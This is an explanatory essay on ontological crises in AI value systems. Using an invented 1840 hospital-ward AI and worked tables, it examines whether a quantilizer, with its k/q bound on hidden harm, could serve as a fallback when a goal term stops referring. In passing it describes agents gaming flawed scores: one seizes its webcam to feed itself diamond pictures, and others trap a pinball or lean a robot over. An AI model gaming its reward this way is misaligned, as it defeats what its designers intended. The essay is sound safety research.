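# Can a quantilizer be the fallback when a term in an AI's goal stops referring to anything?

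## Why would an AI need a fallback when its picture of the world changes?

An artificial agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal over time. To choose sensibly, it has to predict the results of its actions, using a set of states, objects and laws called a world model. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes a world model as a pair of rules. One links the states of the world to the observations they produce, and the other gives the probability that an action will move the world from one state to another. A world model can fit this definition and still be wrong. Levine gives the example of a pizza delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic even though its goal is friendly.

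The goal is specified separately, as a utility function U that scores each way events could unfold. The agent uses the world model to work out how likely each outcome is under each course of action, and takes the course with the highest average score. For the drone, U might be 1 if the pizza reaches the customer and 0 if it does not. "Pizza" and "customer" are value terms, which are words or variables in the goal meant to refer to something in the world. The agent has access to the world only through its model, so a value term works only if something in the model corresponds to it. The drone could not compute U for any flight if its model contained no customers.

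Most learning doesn't change this arrangement. When the drone finds the customer on the balcony and not at the front door, it revises its belief about which state the world is in, but the list of possible states and the scores U gives them stay the same. Levine holds the world model fixed to keep the mathematics simple, and notes that real agents can also learn by revising the model itself. Such a revision can leave U with nothing to score.

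*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the standard statement of the problem, using "ontology" to mean a world model. De Blanc imagines a programmer who builds a model she understands and assigns utilities to its states by hand. The agent later replaces this model, whose states form the set O₀, with a more accurate one, whose states form the set O₁. The utility function U is defined on O₀, but the agent now makes its predictions in O₁, so U has no value for any state the agent expects to bring about. The agent can predict the results of its actions better than before, but it cannot rank them. De Blanc concludes that it must resolve this crisis before it can plan towards its goals.

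De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The programmer defined temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function U depends on temperature, which depends on atoms, so U is no longer well defined. De Blanc proposed a way to map the new states onto the old ones, but he called it ad hoc.

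One could try to avoid this problem by defining the goal over what the agent perceives, since the set of possible sensor inputs stays the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc points out that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, does this by maximizing the values it receives on a reward channel. He rejects the idea because builders care about changes in the world, any signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. According to *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, an agent that wanted pictures of diamonds would end up taking control of its own webcam and feeding it pictures of diamonds. A goal about the world has to be defined through a model of the world, so a change in the model can affect the goal.

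Whether this is a practical worry is open to argument. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, held that it was not yet one, because programmers could always step in and adjust a system by hand. That requires someone to be there. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI could complete, about half the time, software tasks that would take a skilled person about sixteen hours, up from tasks that would take seconds. An agent that runs longer without a person has more opportunity to revise its world model unobserved, although Levine's figure measures task length, not changes of world model. According to Arbital, the problem doesn't require a revolution in physics and would arise much earlier, as soon as an agent found a more efficient way to represent the things it cares about. The case for worrying still rests mostly on thought experiments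 and small constructed models.

### A hospital ward in 1840

Suppose an AI runs a hospital ward around 1840. Its builders believe, as physicians had for some two thousand years, that health is the right balance of four fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. They give the AI the goal of restoring this balance in every patient, and U scores each treatment by how close it brings the patient to it. The AI bleeds patients who have too much blood, purges those who have too much bile, and keeps careful records.

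The AI develops a better world model, which includes cells, organs and infections, from the records and from what it sees under a microscope. Black bile doesn't exist. The other three fluids do, but their proportions don't make a person well or ill in the way the builders thought. The new model predicts much more accurately who will recover, but it contains nothing that U can score, and the beds are still full of patients.

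Some terms turn out to be empty, as "the balance of humours" did. Pärnpuu's example is a machine with the goal of finding the sister of someone who has no sister. Other terms split. A physician in 1840 could write "fever" for both typhus and typhoid, which are different diseases with different causes, so an AI told to cure the fever would find two diseases where its goal names one. Arbital's example is an agent told to make diamonds, which are carbon, by programmers who know nothing of neutrons. The agent discovers that some carbon atoms have two more neutrons than others but form the same chemical bonds. Chemistry cannot settle whether the heavier atoms count as carbon for the purposes of the goal, because that depends on what the programmers would want to count. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where the anatomy may be clear and the disagreement is about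 how much to care.

Reference failure here means that a value term picks out nothing in the new world model, or picks out several different things. It does not include cases where the term still refers to the same thing and the agent has only changed its mind about consequences. If the AI had been told to keep its patients alive and then learned that bleeding weakens them, "alive" would mean what it meant before, and the AI would bleed fewer patients. Similarly, correcting the pizza drone's map does not change what its goal refers to.

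Pärnpuu discusses a medieval machine whose builders think that witches cause disease. It kills witches, measures its success by the level of disease, and at some point notices that the killing has no effect. Pärnpuu calls both this machine's goal and the search for the missing sister "warrantless", but only the machine looking for the sister has nothing left to measure. The witch-hunting machine can drop its theory about witches and look for the real cause of disease, because it can still measure disease. It would be in the same position as the other machine only if its builders had made the eradication of witches the goal in its own right.

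A commenter on Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) distinguished things that are not real from things that are merely not fundamental, and thought the unreal ones far harder to deal with. Temperature is not fundamental, but physicians and engineers still use it, and a good enough translation would find it in the quantum model. No translation could find humoral balance, because it does not exist. When the model first changes, De Blanc's agent and the one on the ward both have a U they cannot compute, and an agent in that position may be unable to tell whether a term has no translation or whether it just hasn't found one yet.

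### What "suspend the goal" leaves open

If an AI has no fallback for when its world model changes, what happens next depends on incidental details of its design. Dai describes a robot that collects spare change around a house and whose goal is written in terms of everyday objects. A prankster "upgrades" its world model to particle physics, and the utility function receives inputs it cannot process. The program crashes, which is tolerable for a household robot.

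In Arbital's example, by contrast, the programmers allow a diamond-making AI to consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees evidence for nuclear physics, the simplest explanation still open to it is that it lives in a classical universe containing an enormous computer, which simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. In effect, it stops caring about nearly all the likely possibilities and acts for the sake of a remote one. Arbital does not claim to know what such an agent would do, which is reason enough not to build one.

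Goal suspension is the more cautious course. The agent stops pursuing the affected goal until somebody has settled what it means. The AI on the ward probably should end up aiming at health, since its builders plainly wanted healthy patients. But health has to be turned into a score, and the treatments that score best for long life will differ from those that score best for freedom from pain or early discharge. If the AI picks one of these scores by itself, it makes a decision about values that nobody gave it to make. Suspending the goal leaves that decision to the people entitled to make it.

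The AI also cannot keep the old picture for its goal and use the new one only for prediction. Dai thinks people do something like this, seeing the world as made of persons and things but using physics when they need a better forecast. This works because persons and things still more or less exist in the physical picture. On the ward, the same approach would have the AI keep bleeding patients for the sake of a balance it knows does not exist.

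Arbital recommends that an agent query its programmers when a term becomes ambiguous, but warns that "programmer" is itself a term in the agent's world model and can fail like any other. A commenter on the same page finds the warning overdone. The commenter argues that nobody would sensibly define a programmer by pointing at parts of a fixed model, and that whatever process taught the agent the word from its perceptions could teach it again under the new physics. That is a fair reply where programmers still exist in the new picture, and it considerably weakens examples in which someone writes the goal directly into one model of the world. It does not help with "humours", because relearning the word cannot give it anything to refer to. Even an agent that knows whom to ask must wait for an answer, and the wait could be long if the experts disagree.

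While its goal is suspended, the AI is still in charge of a ward. Suspending the goal doesn't determine what the AI should do instead. If it does nothing, patients go without water, and a treatment begun in the morning stays half finished. The AI can't use the missing goal to choose between doing nothing and acting. If U is undefined, it ranks no actions, and if the designers patch it to return the same number for everything, changing the linen and burning it get the same score. So the AI needs a fallback, a rule to act on while the goal is suspended. Shutting down and handing control to a nurse are both fallbacks, but neither will do if the patients need care tonight and there is no nurse.

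### The proposal and two doubts about it

One candidate is the quantilizer, an agent designed for a related problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the design, by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taylor was concerned with utility functions that leave out something the operators care about. For example, an agent might be set to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If it searches for the highest-scoring plan, it is liable to find one that causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts with a collection of actions that people trust, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the better part of the ranking. This is a form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal in a way that deliberately stops short of the highest-scoring action.

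On the ward, the trusted actions would be those of a careful physician of the day: rest, broth, clean linen, opium for pain, a purge, some bleeding. The AI would rank them by whatever score it has and choose at random among the better ones. This is attractive for an agent with a suspended goal because it can keep acting while staying within what a decent doctor might have done. A free search for the best plan could lead to treatments that no doctor has ever tried.

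But the description of the trusted actions comes from the same medicine as the goal. A quantilizer draws its actions from a base distribution, which assigns each action a probability, so somebody had to describe what careful physicians on the ward do before the AI could imitate them. An entry in the ward book might record that the physician bled a patient to relieve a fullness of blood, or gave a purge to draw off black bile. The purge was real, but black bile does not exist. The builders also sorted their cases by humour, so the book groups together patients whom the new model would separate. And they trusted the careful physician partly because they believed those treatments restored the balance of the humours. It is unclear how much of the description, or of the trust, carries over into the new world model.

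Another doubt concerns the size of "the better part." The quantile sets this size, which might be the best tenth of the trusted actions or the best half. The smaller the quantile, the more the agent relies on the score and the less it keeps to ordinary practice. Someone choosing a tenth in 1840 would have weighed the harm that U might miss against the expected gain in U, which was an estimate of how much closer the patients' humours would come to balance. That setting stays in the program after the agent drops humours from its picture of the world, although the estimates behind it no longer describe anything.

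## How does a quantilizer work, and what does it guarantee?

The designer of a quantilizer supplies a base distribution γ over actions, a utility function U and a quantile q, a number above 0 and at most 1. The agent ranks the available actions by U, then works down from the top, adding up the probability γ gives each action, until the total reaches q. It discards the remaining actions and randomly picks one of those it kept, with the same relative odds as under γ. If γ describes a careful physician who would prescribe mild bleeding twice as often as heavy bleeding, and the agent keeps both, it will also prescribe mild bleeding twice as often.

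Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses action a. If a lies wholly inside the part the agent keeps, Q(a) = γ(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the kept probabilities add up to 1. If a lies wholly outside, Q(a) = 0. The total usually passes q partway through some action, and the agent then counts only as much of that action's probability as it needs to reach q. Designers need a rule for actions that tie at this threshold. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, orders tied actions arbitrarily, as Taylor did. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, splits the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ. The guarantee below holds under either rule.

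With q = 1, the agent discards nothing and samples from γ, which is imitation. As q shrinks towards 0, the agent ends up choosing the highest-scoring action to which γ gives any probability. This is nearly maximization, except that an unrestricted maximizer could also choose an action to which γ gives zero probability.

Taylor's design is a formal version of an older idea, satisficing, which means accepting any action that clears some minimum score. A well-known weakness of satisficing is that a plan with an enormous score also clears the minimum, so a satisficer may build a maximizer to do its task. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can potentially avoid this problem, because building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the people γ is based on almost never hand their decisions to a maximizer, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, however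 high the plan scores. Likewise, a quantilizer told to cure cancer would be unlikely to lower the cancer rate by giving people some other fatal illness, because γ would give that plan a very low probability.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) are less reassured, pointing out in *Embedded Agency* that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents. Both claims can be true, because the protection comes from how rarely such actions occur in γ. It is strong when γ describes a physician's routine and weaker when γ describes the work of someone who writes software all day.

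### The ward in numbers

Suppose the AI in the 1840 ward still believes in humours, so it can still apply U, and has five treatments to choose from. For each treatment, γ is the probability that a careful physician would choose it. The hidden cost c is the harm to the patient that U leaves out, measured in the same units as U. The numbers are invented.

| Treatment | Probability under γ | U | Hidden cost c | Probability at q = 0.5 | Probability at q = 0.1 |
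|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested purge | 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Heavy bleeding | 0.10 | 8 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Mild bleeding | 0.19 | 6 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Fresh air | 0.30 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rest | 0.40 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The physician's average hidden cost, k, is 0.19 × 1 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.69. More than half of it comes from a purge that the physician tries once in a hundred cases.

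At q = 0.5, the AI keeps the purge and both kinds of bleeding, which have a total probability of 0.30 under γ. It takes the remaining 0.20 from fresh air, then divides each kept probability by 0.5, which doubles it. At q = 0.1, the AI keeps the purge and nine tenths of the probability of heavy bleeding, then multiplies each kept probability by ten.

| Agent | Average U | Expected hidden cost | Bound, k/q |
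|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 4.04 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 5.68 | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Maximizer | 10 | 100 | none from q |

Going from imitation to q = 0.1 roughly doubles the average score and multiplies the hidden harm by more than eight. Subtracting harm from score gives 2.35 for imitation, 2.30 at q = 0.5 and −6.3 at q = 0.1. The AI cannot do this subtraction because it sees only the column for U, which improves at every step. Demski and Garrabrant describe the quantile as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, while the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

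### Why the hidden cost stays within k/q

A quantilizer gives each action in the kept part probability γ(a)/q, the threshold action at most γ(a)/q, and each discarded action zero. So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, which means the quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ.

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q and c(a) is never negative, so each term is at most γ(a) × c(a) / q. The sum is therefore at most k/q, where k is the base distribution's expected hidden cost, the sum of γ(a) × c(a). This bound is ten times k when q = 0.1 and a hundred times k when q = 0.01.

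The proof assumes nothing about the score U, which only decides which actions the agent keeps, so the bound holds even if U is wildly wrong. In the ward table, the bound is exact at q = 0.5 because the AI has kept every treatment that does any hidden harm. At q = 0.1 it has dropped mild bleeding and a little of the heavy bleeding, so the expected harm is somewhat below the bound.

Only k ties the bound to the real world. Carey's case for a small k is that a teacher may forget to write a requirement into U but should still follow it in practice. A physician, for example, might never think to tell the AI "do not poison the patient", but seldom poisons anyone. Demski and Garrabrant compare the result to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

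The guarantee requires only that the average hidden cost under γ be finite, so a single action can be arbitrarily harmful if it is rare enough. A commenter on Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) thought the guarantee required a ceiling on the cost of each action. Jermyn doubted that anyone could find useful bounds on the cost. The same doubt applies to k, since a finite average is not much help to a designer if nobody can estimate it.

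In some settings, k is not fixed. A discussion of Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the example of a school that chooses a teacher at random from those whose pupils score above some threshold. This works if the amount of false performance among the candidates is fixed. If the teachers know about the threshold and coach their pupils for the test, false performance can grow without limit. The bound also covers only a single decision, and it loosens when the agent makes many.

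### What Taylor's optimality results assume

Taylor also proved that, under these conditions, no other rule does better. If an agent's expected hidden cost must be at most 1/q times the physician's for all nonnegative hidden costs, the agent cannot make any action more than 1/q times likelier than γ does. This is because all the hidden cost could fall on one action, and the agent's expected cost would then be the physician's multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities of choosing that action.

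Each action can therefore have a probability of at most γ(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest average U within these limits by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The other optimality result concerns guaranteed performance, the lowest possible average of U minus hidden cost when the designer knows only k. Suppose a rule for choosing actions multiplies the probability of any action under γ by at most t. In the worst case, all the hidden cost falls on the action whose probability rises by that factor, and the rule's expected cost is k × t. A quantilizer with q = 1/t has the same worst case and an average U at least as high. The maximizer on the ward makes the purge a hundred times likelier, so its worst case is 169. Its cost in the table is only 100 because some of the hidden cost falls on the bleeding. A rule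 that can choose an action with zero probability under γ has no guaranteed performance, because k doesn't limit that action's hidden cost.

This last point counts against some natural compromises, such as having the agent maximize U plus a bonus for actions that are likely under γ. If the bonus were the natural logarithm of the probability, the AI on the ward would choose heavy bleeding every time. That would make heavy bleeding ten times likelier than it is with the physician, the same factor as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and the average U would be 8 instead of 8.2. But if the ward book lists heavy bleeding by the exact number of ounces, each entry is very rare under γ and the agent still picks just one, so the factor can become enormous. The quantilizer spreads its choice over all the entries, so its factor stays at ten. Carey shows that in a continuous space of actions, any rule that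 always picks one action can do unboundedly badly.

If the AI on the ward also discarded the top hundredth of the ranking, where the strangest plans are, and sampled from the rest of the top tenth, it would always choose heavy bleeding, at a cost of 5 instead of 14.5. But the designer would have to know that the hidden harm is concentrated at the top. Without that knowledge, the cut makes the guarantee worse, because the AI samples from 0.09 of the distribution instead of 0.10, and the bound rises from 16.9 to about 18.8. Taylor's results are about the worst case. A designer who knows how the errors in U are distributed can sometimes do better with another rule, such as picking a single action at a well-chosen percentile, though such rules can be sensitive to small mistakes about the distribution.

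MIRI mentions a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which requires the agent to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. This might gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm. Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from, because the algorithm seemed the same as ordinary quantilization.

### If U also leaves out benefits

The second step of the proof fails if hidden costs can be negative, that is, if some actions do good that U does not count. Suppose rest does the patient a hidden 10 units of good, and the purge does 500 units of harm instead of 100. The physician's average hidden cost is still 1.69, because the benefit of rest offsets the added harm of the occasional purge. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never prescribes rest, so its expected hidden cost is 0.10 × 500 + 0.90 × 5 = 54.5, more than three times the supposed bound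 of 16.9.

Carey corrects the theorem for cases in which the hidden benefit of any action is at most some number b, changing the bound to k/q + b(1 − q)/q. With b = 10 and q = 0.1, the bound rises to 106.9, which is above the 54.5 but too loose to be of much use. If hidden benefits have no limit, this bound fails too.

The best rule then depends on the harms. If they are unlimited as well, Carey proves that imitation is the only rule with any guarantee, because only imitation keeps the average at k. If the harms have a ceiling but the benefits do not, no rule can lose more than the ceiling, so a quantilizer still has a guarantee. But the best guarantee comes from either imitation or outright maximization, because an agent that accepts the risk of the maximum harm may as well choose the action with the highest score.

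Taylor recognised a version of this problem, in which ordinary actions may have very large distant effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel over a person's whole behaviour. A quantilizer could keep most of the harm and lose the good that offset it. Carey concluded in *When to use quantilization* that we should assume unlimited effects in both directions for an AI acting autonomously on fully general tasks, which leaves only imitation. He thought the question was open for narrower tasks. Treating a single patient is a fairly good candidate for a narrow task, but only if treatments have no large benefits that U misses, and a score based on humours could easily miss some.

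### Drawing samples instead of listing probabilities

The ward table has only five rows, but nobody could write out the probability of everything a physician might do, so a working quantilizer needs a way to draw samples from γ. Jermyn suggests a generative model, a program trained to produce new examples like those it has seen. One could prompt a language model trained on human writing to describe how a good person would do the task.

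The simplest method is to draw N samples, score them, keep the best fraction q, and choose one of those at random. This approximation preserves the bound on the probability ratio. An action a appears N × γ(a) times on average among the N samples, and the agent picks any given sample with probability at most 1/(qN), so it picks a with probability at most γ(a)/q. This holds for every N that makes qN a whole number. Alternatively, the agent can use a first batch of samples to estimate the threshold score, then keep drawing new samples until one reaches it, which takes about 1/q draws.

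An easier method still is best-of-N, in which the agent draws N samples and takes the one with the highest score. Best-of-10 is the crudest version of a quantilizer with q = 0.1, since it keeps the top one of ten samples. It has the same worst-case bound of ten times k, but about a third of the time none of the ten samples comes from the top tenth of γ, and the agent takes a more ordinary action. On the ward, best-of-10 gives the purge in 9.6 per cent of cases, heavy bleeding in 59 per cent and mild bleeding in 28 per cent. The average U is 7.5 and the expected hidden cost is 12.8, against 8.2 and 14.5 for the exact quantilizer.

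Best-of-N looks better when measured by KL divergence, which is an average of how far one distribution departs from another, in units called nats. When every action is rare under γ, best-of-10 departs from γ by about 1.4 nats and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 by about 2.3. Designers of language models often penalise KL divergence to keep a model near a trusted one. But the average can be small even when one action has become far more likely. An agent that gives a 1 per cent chance to an action that has a one-in-a-billion chance under γ has made that action ten million times likelier, and this can add as little as 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. A limit on KL divergence alone therefore does not give Taylor's bound, whereas best-of-N does, because it never multiplies a probability by more than N.

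Each halving of q doubles the number of samples a quantilizer must draw. Jermyn thought the gain too small to justify the extra computation and expected developers to do better by training larger models for longer. One reply was that a quantilizer does not have to outperform the generative model it samples from, because its purpose is to be safer than a system with no such model behind it. Developers could also avoid some of the computation by training a second model on the selected samples. For very small q, there seems to be no efficient general method. According to the entry *Quantilization* on the forum site GreaterWrong, the quantilizer is more a theoretical tool than a design one could build. That description is too strong for moderate values such as 0.1, where a few dozen samples are enough if developers have a γ worth sampling from.

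Carey tested quantilizers on three video games and simulations, each with a flawed score. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, but the score rewarded only being far to the right. In another, a simulated hopping robot had to travel forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game with its usual score, but Carey counted it as cheating to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned to copy the best-scoring fraction of several hundred to several thousand human games.

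In all three, an agent trained to maximize the score found the flaw. The car sat on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents every time. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer for the hopping robot also clearly beat plain imitation, but those for the car and the pinball game did somewhat worse. Pinball was the only one of the three in which the hidden reward could not be positive, and so the only one covered by Taylor's guarantee. Even there, the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and Carey's agents only approximated one by imperfectly imitating the best samples of human play.

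### The objection that a quantilizer is a weak optimizer

A quantilizer with a quantile of q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. In bits, this limit is log₂(1/q), where one bit is enough to choose between two options. Picking the top quarter of a distribution takes 2 bits, and picking the top tenth (q = 0.1) takes about 3.3.

One critic has turned this into an argument against the whole design. The critic argues that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ is, for practical purposes, the same as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits, give or take a constant. If the actions are strategies written as strings of bits, there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies of at most n bits, so the best one makes up at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of them. A quantilizer that samples uniformly from these strategies with q = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ must therefore return the best one or another just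 as good.

The argument also works in reverse. In a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies, about one in every 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ fraction, so the first of these should appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ places. An optimizer can specify that place in roughly n bits, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by limiting its output, and were generally not satisfied with that approach. The critic concluded that quantilizers fail for the same reason.

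The argument relies on the assumption that a strategy that takes n bits to write down comes up about once in 2ⁿ random draws from γ, which is roughly true if γ consists of random programs. If a humanoid robot has to make coffee and γ consists of random signals to its motors, nearly every sample leaves the robot twitching on the floor. q then has to be tiny before the robot does anything useful, which means the agent contributes a great many bits of selection. If γ instead comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time, q = 1/4 is enough to do better than they do. The agent then contributes only 2 bits, which amounts to choosing among four human attempts.

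The equivalence still holds in the second case, but it is much less alarming because 2 bits cannot move the output far from what the people at the joystick were going to do. On the ward, the AI would need about 6.6 bits to be sure of getting the untested purge. With q = 0.1 it has 3.3, which raises the purge's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The comparison covers only the choice of output, though. A system that searches very hard internally to produce 2 bits could conceivably affect the world by some other route, such as interfering with its own hardware, while a program that sorts a few samples is unlikely to do that. The objection also returns when q is very small, even for human actions, since people do occasionally type programs they don't understand into a computer.

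## What is left of a quantilizer when its utility function loses a term?

The k/q bound holds however wrong the utility function U is, so a change of world model that ruins U doesn't affect it, provided the base distribution γ is still trustworthy. But the extra risk of harm may no longer be justified, because a higher score on U may no longer be worth having.

How much the agent still gains depends on what has happened to U. U may have nothing left to score, or it may lose one term and keep the others. The program may also keep computing the old score after the thing it measured turns out not to exist.

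### When every action ties

Suppose the balance of humours was the whole goal, and the designers have patched U to return the same number for everything. The five treatments in the ward table now tie, so the choice depends entirely on the rule for ties.

Taylor's first definition of a quantilizer, from 2015, divides probability among tied actions in proportion to γ. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a mathematical paper on which ways of choosing lead agents to seek power, does the same. When all actions tie, the agent gives each one probability q × γ(a), then divides by q as usual, which leaves γ(a). The agent therefore imitates γ, whatever q the designer chose. On the ward, the expected hidden cost of an AI with q = 0.1 would drop from 14.5 to 1.69 when its goal failed, without anybody changing a setting.

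The other option is to break ties in a fixed order, which Carey allows. This makes little difference when a few actions tie at the threshold, but when they all tie, the agent takes the first tenth of the list. In alphabetical order, fresh air comes first and the patient comes to no harm. In reverse alphabetical order, the untested purge comes first, and the agent gives it in 10 per cent of cases, at an expected hidden cost of 10. The old order is the most likely in practice, because many sorting programs keep tied items in their original order. If the list was already sorted by humoral score, the AI would go on prescribing heavy bleeding nine times in ten after learning that there are no humours. The expected hidden cost is within the bound of 16.9 every time, but the agent runs that risk for no gain.

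Shuffling the list before each decision helps less than one might expect. The purge comes first in one shuffle out of five, and the agent then gives it with probability 0.1, so it gives the purge 2 per cent of the time, twice the physician's rate. The expected hidden harm is about 3.5. A shuffle treats the five entries alike even though the physician uses some far more often than others, so the result depends on how finely the ward book divides its treatments.

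A quantilizer that works by drawing samples mostly avoids this problem. If it draws N treatments from γ, they all tie, and it picks one at random, the result is an ordinary draw from γ. A version that keeps drawing until a sample reaches a stored threshold is less safe. If the threshold is 8 and the patched U returns 0 for every treatment, no sample ever passes, so the AI keeps drawing and never chooses a treatment for the patient.

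### When one term of several is lost

Suppose the builders gave the AI two equally weighted aims, relieving pain and balancing the humours, each scored from 0 to 1. If the AI's world model changes and humoral balance no longer refers to anything, the AI can still rank treatments by pain relief alone.

The builders wanted balanced humours for the sake of health, so let h(a) be the health that treatment a actually brings, again from 0 to 1. The AI cannot compute h. The hidden cost of a treatment is its shortfall from the maximum, c(a) = 1 − h(a), so its full value is pain relief + h(a) = pain relief + 1 − c(a). Because this cost is never negative, it meets the condition for the k/q bound, where k is the average shortfall in the physician's ordinary practice.

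Taylor designed quantilizers for this situation. If ordinary treatments fall short by 0.1 on average, a quantilizer's expected shortfall is at most 0.2 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.1 the bound is 1.0, which is uninformative because no treatment can fall short by more than 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is informative only when q is larger than k, the average shortfall of ordinary treatments.

The following invented figures are for a patient in pain.

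| Treatment | Probability under γ | Pain relief | Shortfall in health | Probability at q = 0.5 | Probability at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy opium | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Light opium | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rest and broth | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |

The next table adds pain relief and health together. The guaranteed total is the total the designer can count on if they know only that k = 0.1 and that no shortfall exceeds 1.

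| Agent | Average pain relief | Average shortfall | Limit on shortfall | Actual total | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| Maximizer | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

With q = 0.5, the AI relieves more pain than the physician but does slightly worse on health. Its actual and guaranteed totals are both higher than imitation's. With q = 0.1, it still does well, but the designer could not have known that in advance.

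Measuring the hidden cost from the maximum keeps it positive, but measuring it from ordinary practice, which scores 0.9 for health on average, gives the same bound. The average hidden cost is then zero, but a treatment can do up to 0.1 better than ordinary practice, so the bound must include Carey's correction for hidden benefits, b(1 − q)/q with b = 0.1. The AI can then fall below ordinary practice by at most 0.1 at q = 0.5 and 0.9 at q = 0.1, which are the same shortfalls from the maximum as before, 0.2 and 1.0.

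The definition does need a maximum. Arbital's diamond-making agent wants as many diamonds as possible, so there is no top score from which to measure a shortfall. If a value like that drops out of U, the hidden effects can be good without limit, and the k/q bound does not apply.

Suppose a term splits in two, as when "fever" turns out to cover both typhus and typhoid. There are then two candidate costs, the shortfall in treating each disease, and each has its own average under γ and so its own bound. The proof works for any nonnegative cost, so both bounds hold at once, and the AI can rely on them without first deciding which disease the builders meant.

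### When the agent keeps the old ranking

A score can still be computable when the thing it was supposed to measure doesn't exist. If the builders computed humoral balance from outward signs, such as the colour of the blood in the bowl or the amount of bile the patient brings up, the program can still compute it after the AI has dropped humours from its world model. No error appears, and the quantilizer ranks treatments exactly as before.

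The quantilizer now selects for whatever the high-scoring treatments have in common, which in the ward table is the removal of fluid. The physician bleeds or purges 30 per cent of patients, while the quantilizer does so to 60 per cent at q = 0.5 and to all of them at q = 0.1. The hidden costs are the same as before the change, 3.38 and 14.5 respectively, but the gain in U that came with them no longer measures anything.

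Suppose the treatments do no good and only cause hidden harm. Then U overstates the value of each treatment by its U score plus its hidden harm, and the bound must use this whole overstatement. Its average under γ is 4.04 + 1.69 = 5.73. The designer's guarantee at q = 0.5 is the quantilizer's average score minus the bound, 5.68 − 5.73/0.5, or about −5.8. Imitation gets 4.04 − 5.73 = −1.69.

The same holds for any numbers, as long as U is never negative. A quantilizer's average score is then at most 1/q times the physician's, for the same reason that its hidden cost is. The overstatement takes away at least as much as the score adds, so the guarantee is at most −k/q and the best choice is always q = 1. Taylor also considered letting the agent decline to act whenever it could not guarantee a positive result, and by that rule this AI would do nothing. But her formula values doing nothing at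 exactly zero, and on a ward full of patients it is worth much less.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a comparable result for an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each, where some observed rewards are false. One agent in the paper quantilizes by choosing at random among the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ. Under favourable conditions, its long-run average true reward is at least δ times the fraction of those states whose observed rewards are true. If a tenth of those rewards are false, the guarantee is 0.9δ. If the reward measures an empty term, all of them are false and the guarantee is zero.

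An old ranking might still be worth keeping if, among the things people actually do, high scores tend to accompany good results. Carey's hopping robot beat plain imitation by copying the human runs with the most forward lean. Nobody values leaning for itself, but it goes with a good gait in people, and the runs with the most lean tended to be better. The AI on the ward could check its records to see whether patients with "balanced" humours recovered more often, although somebody would first have to define recovery.

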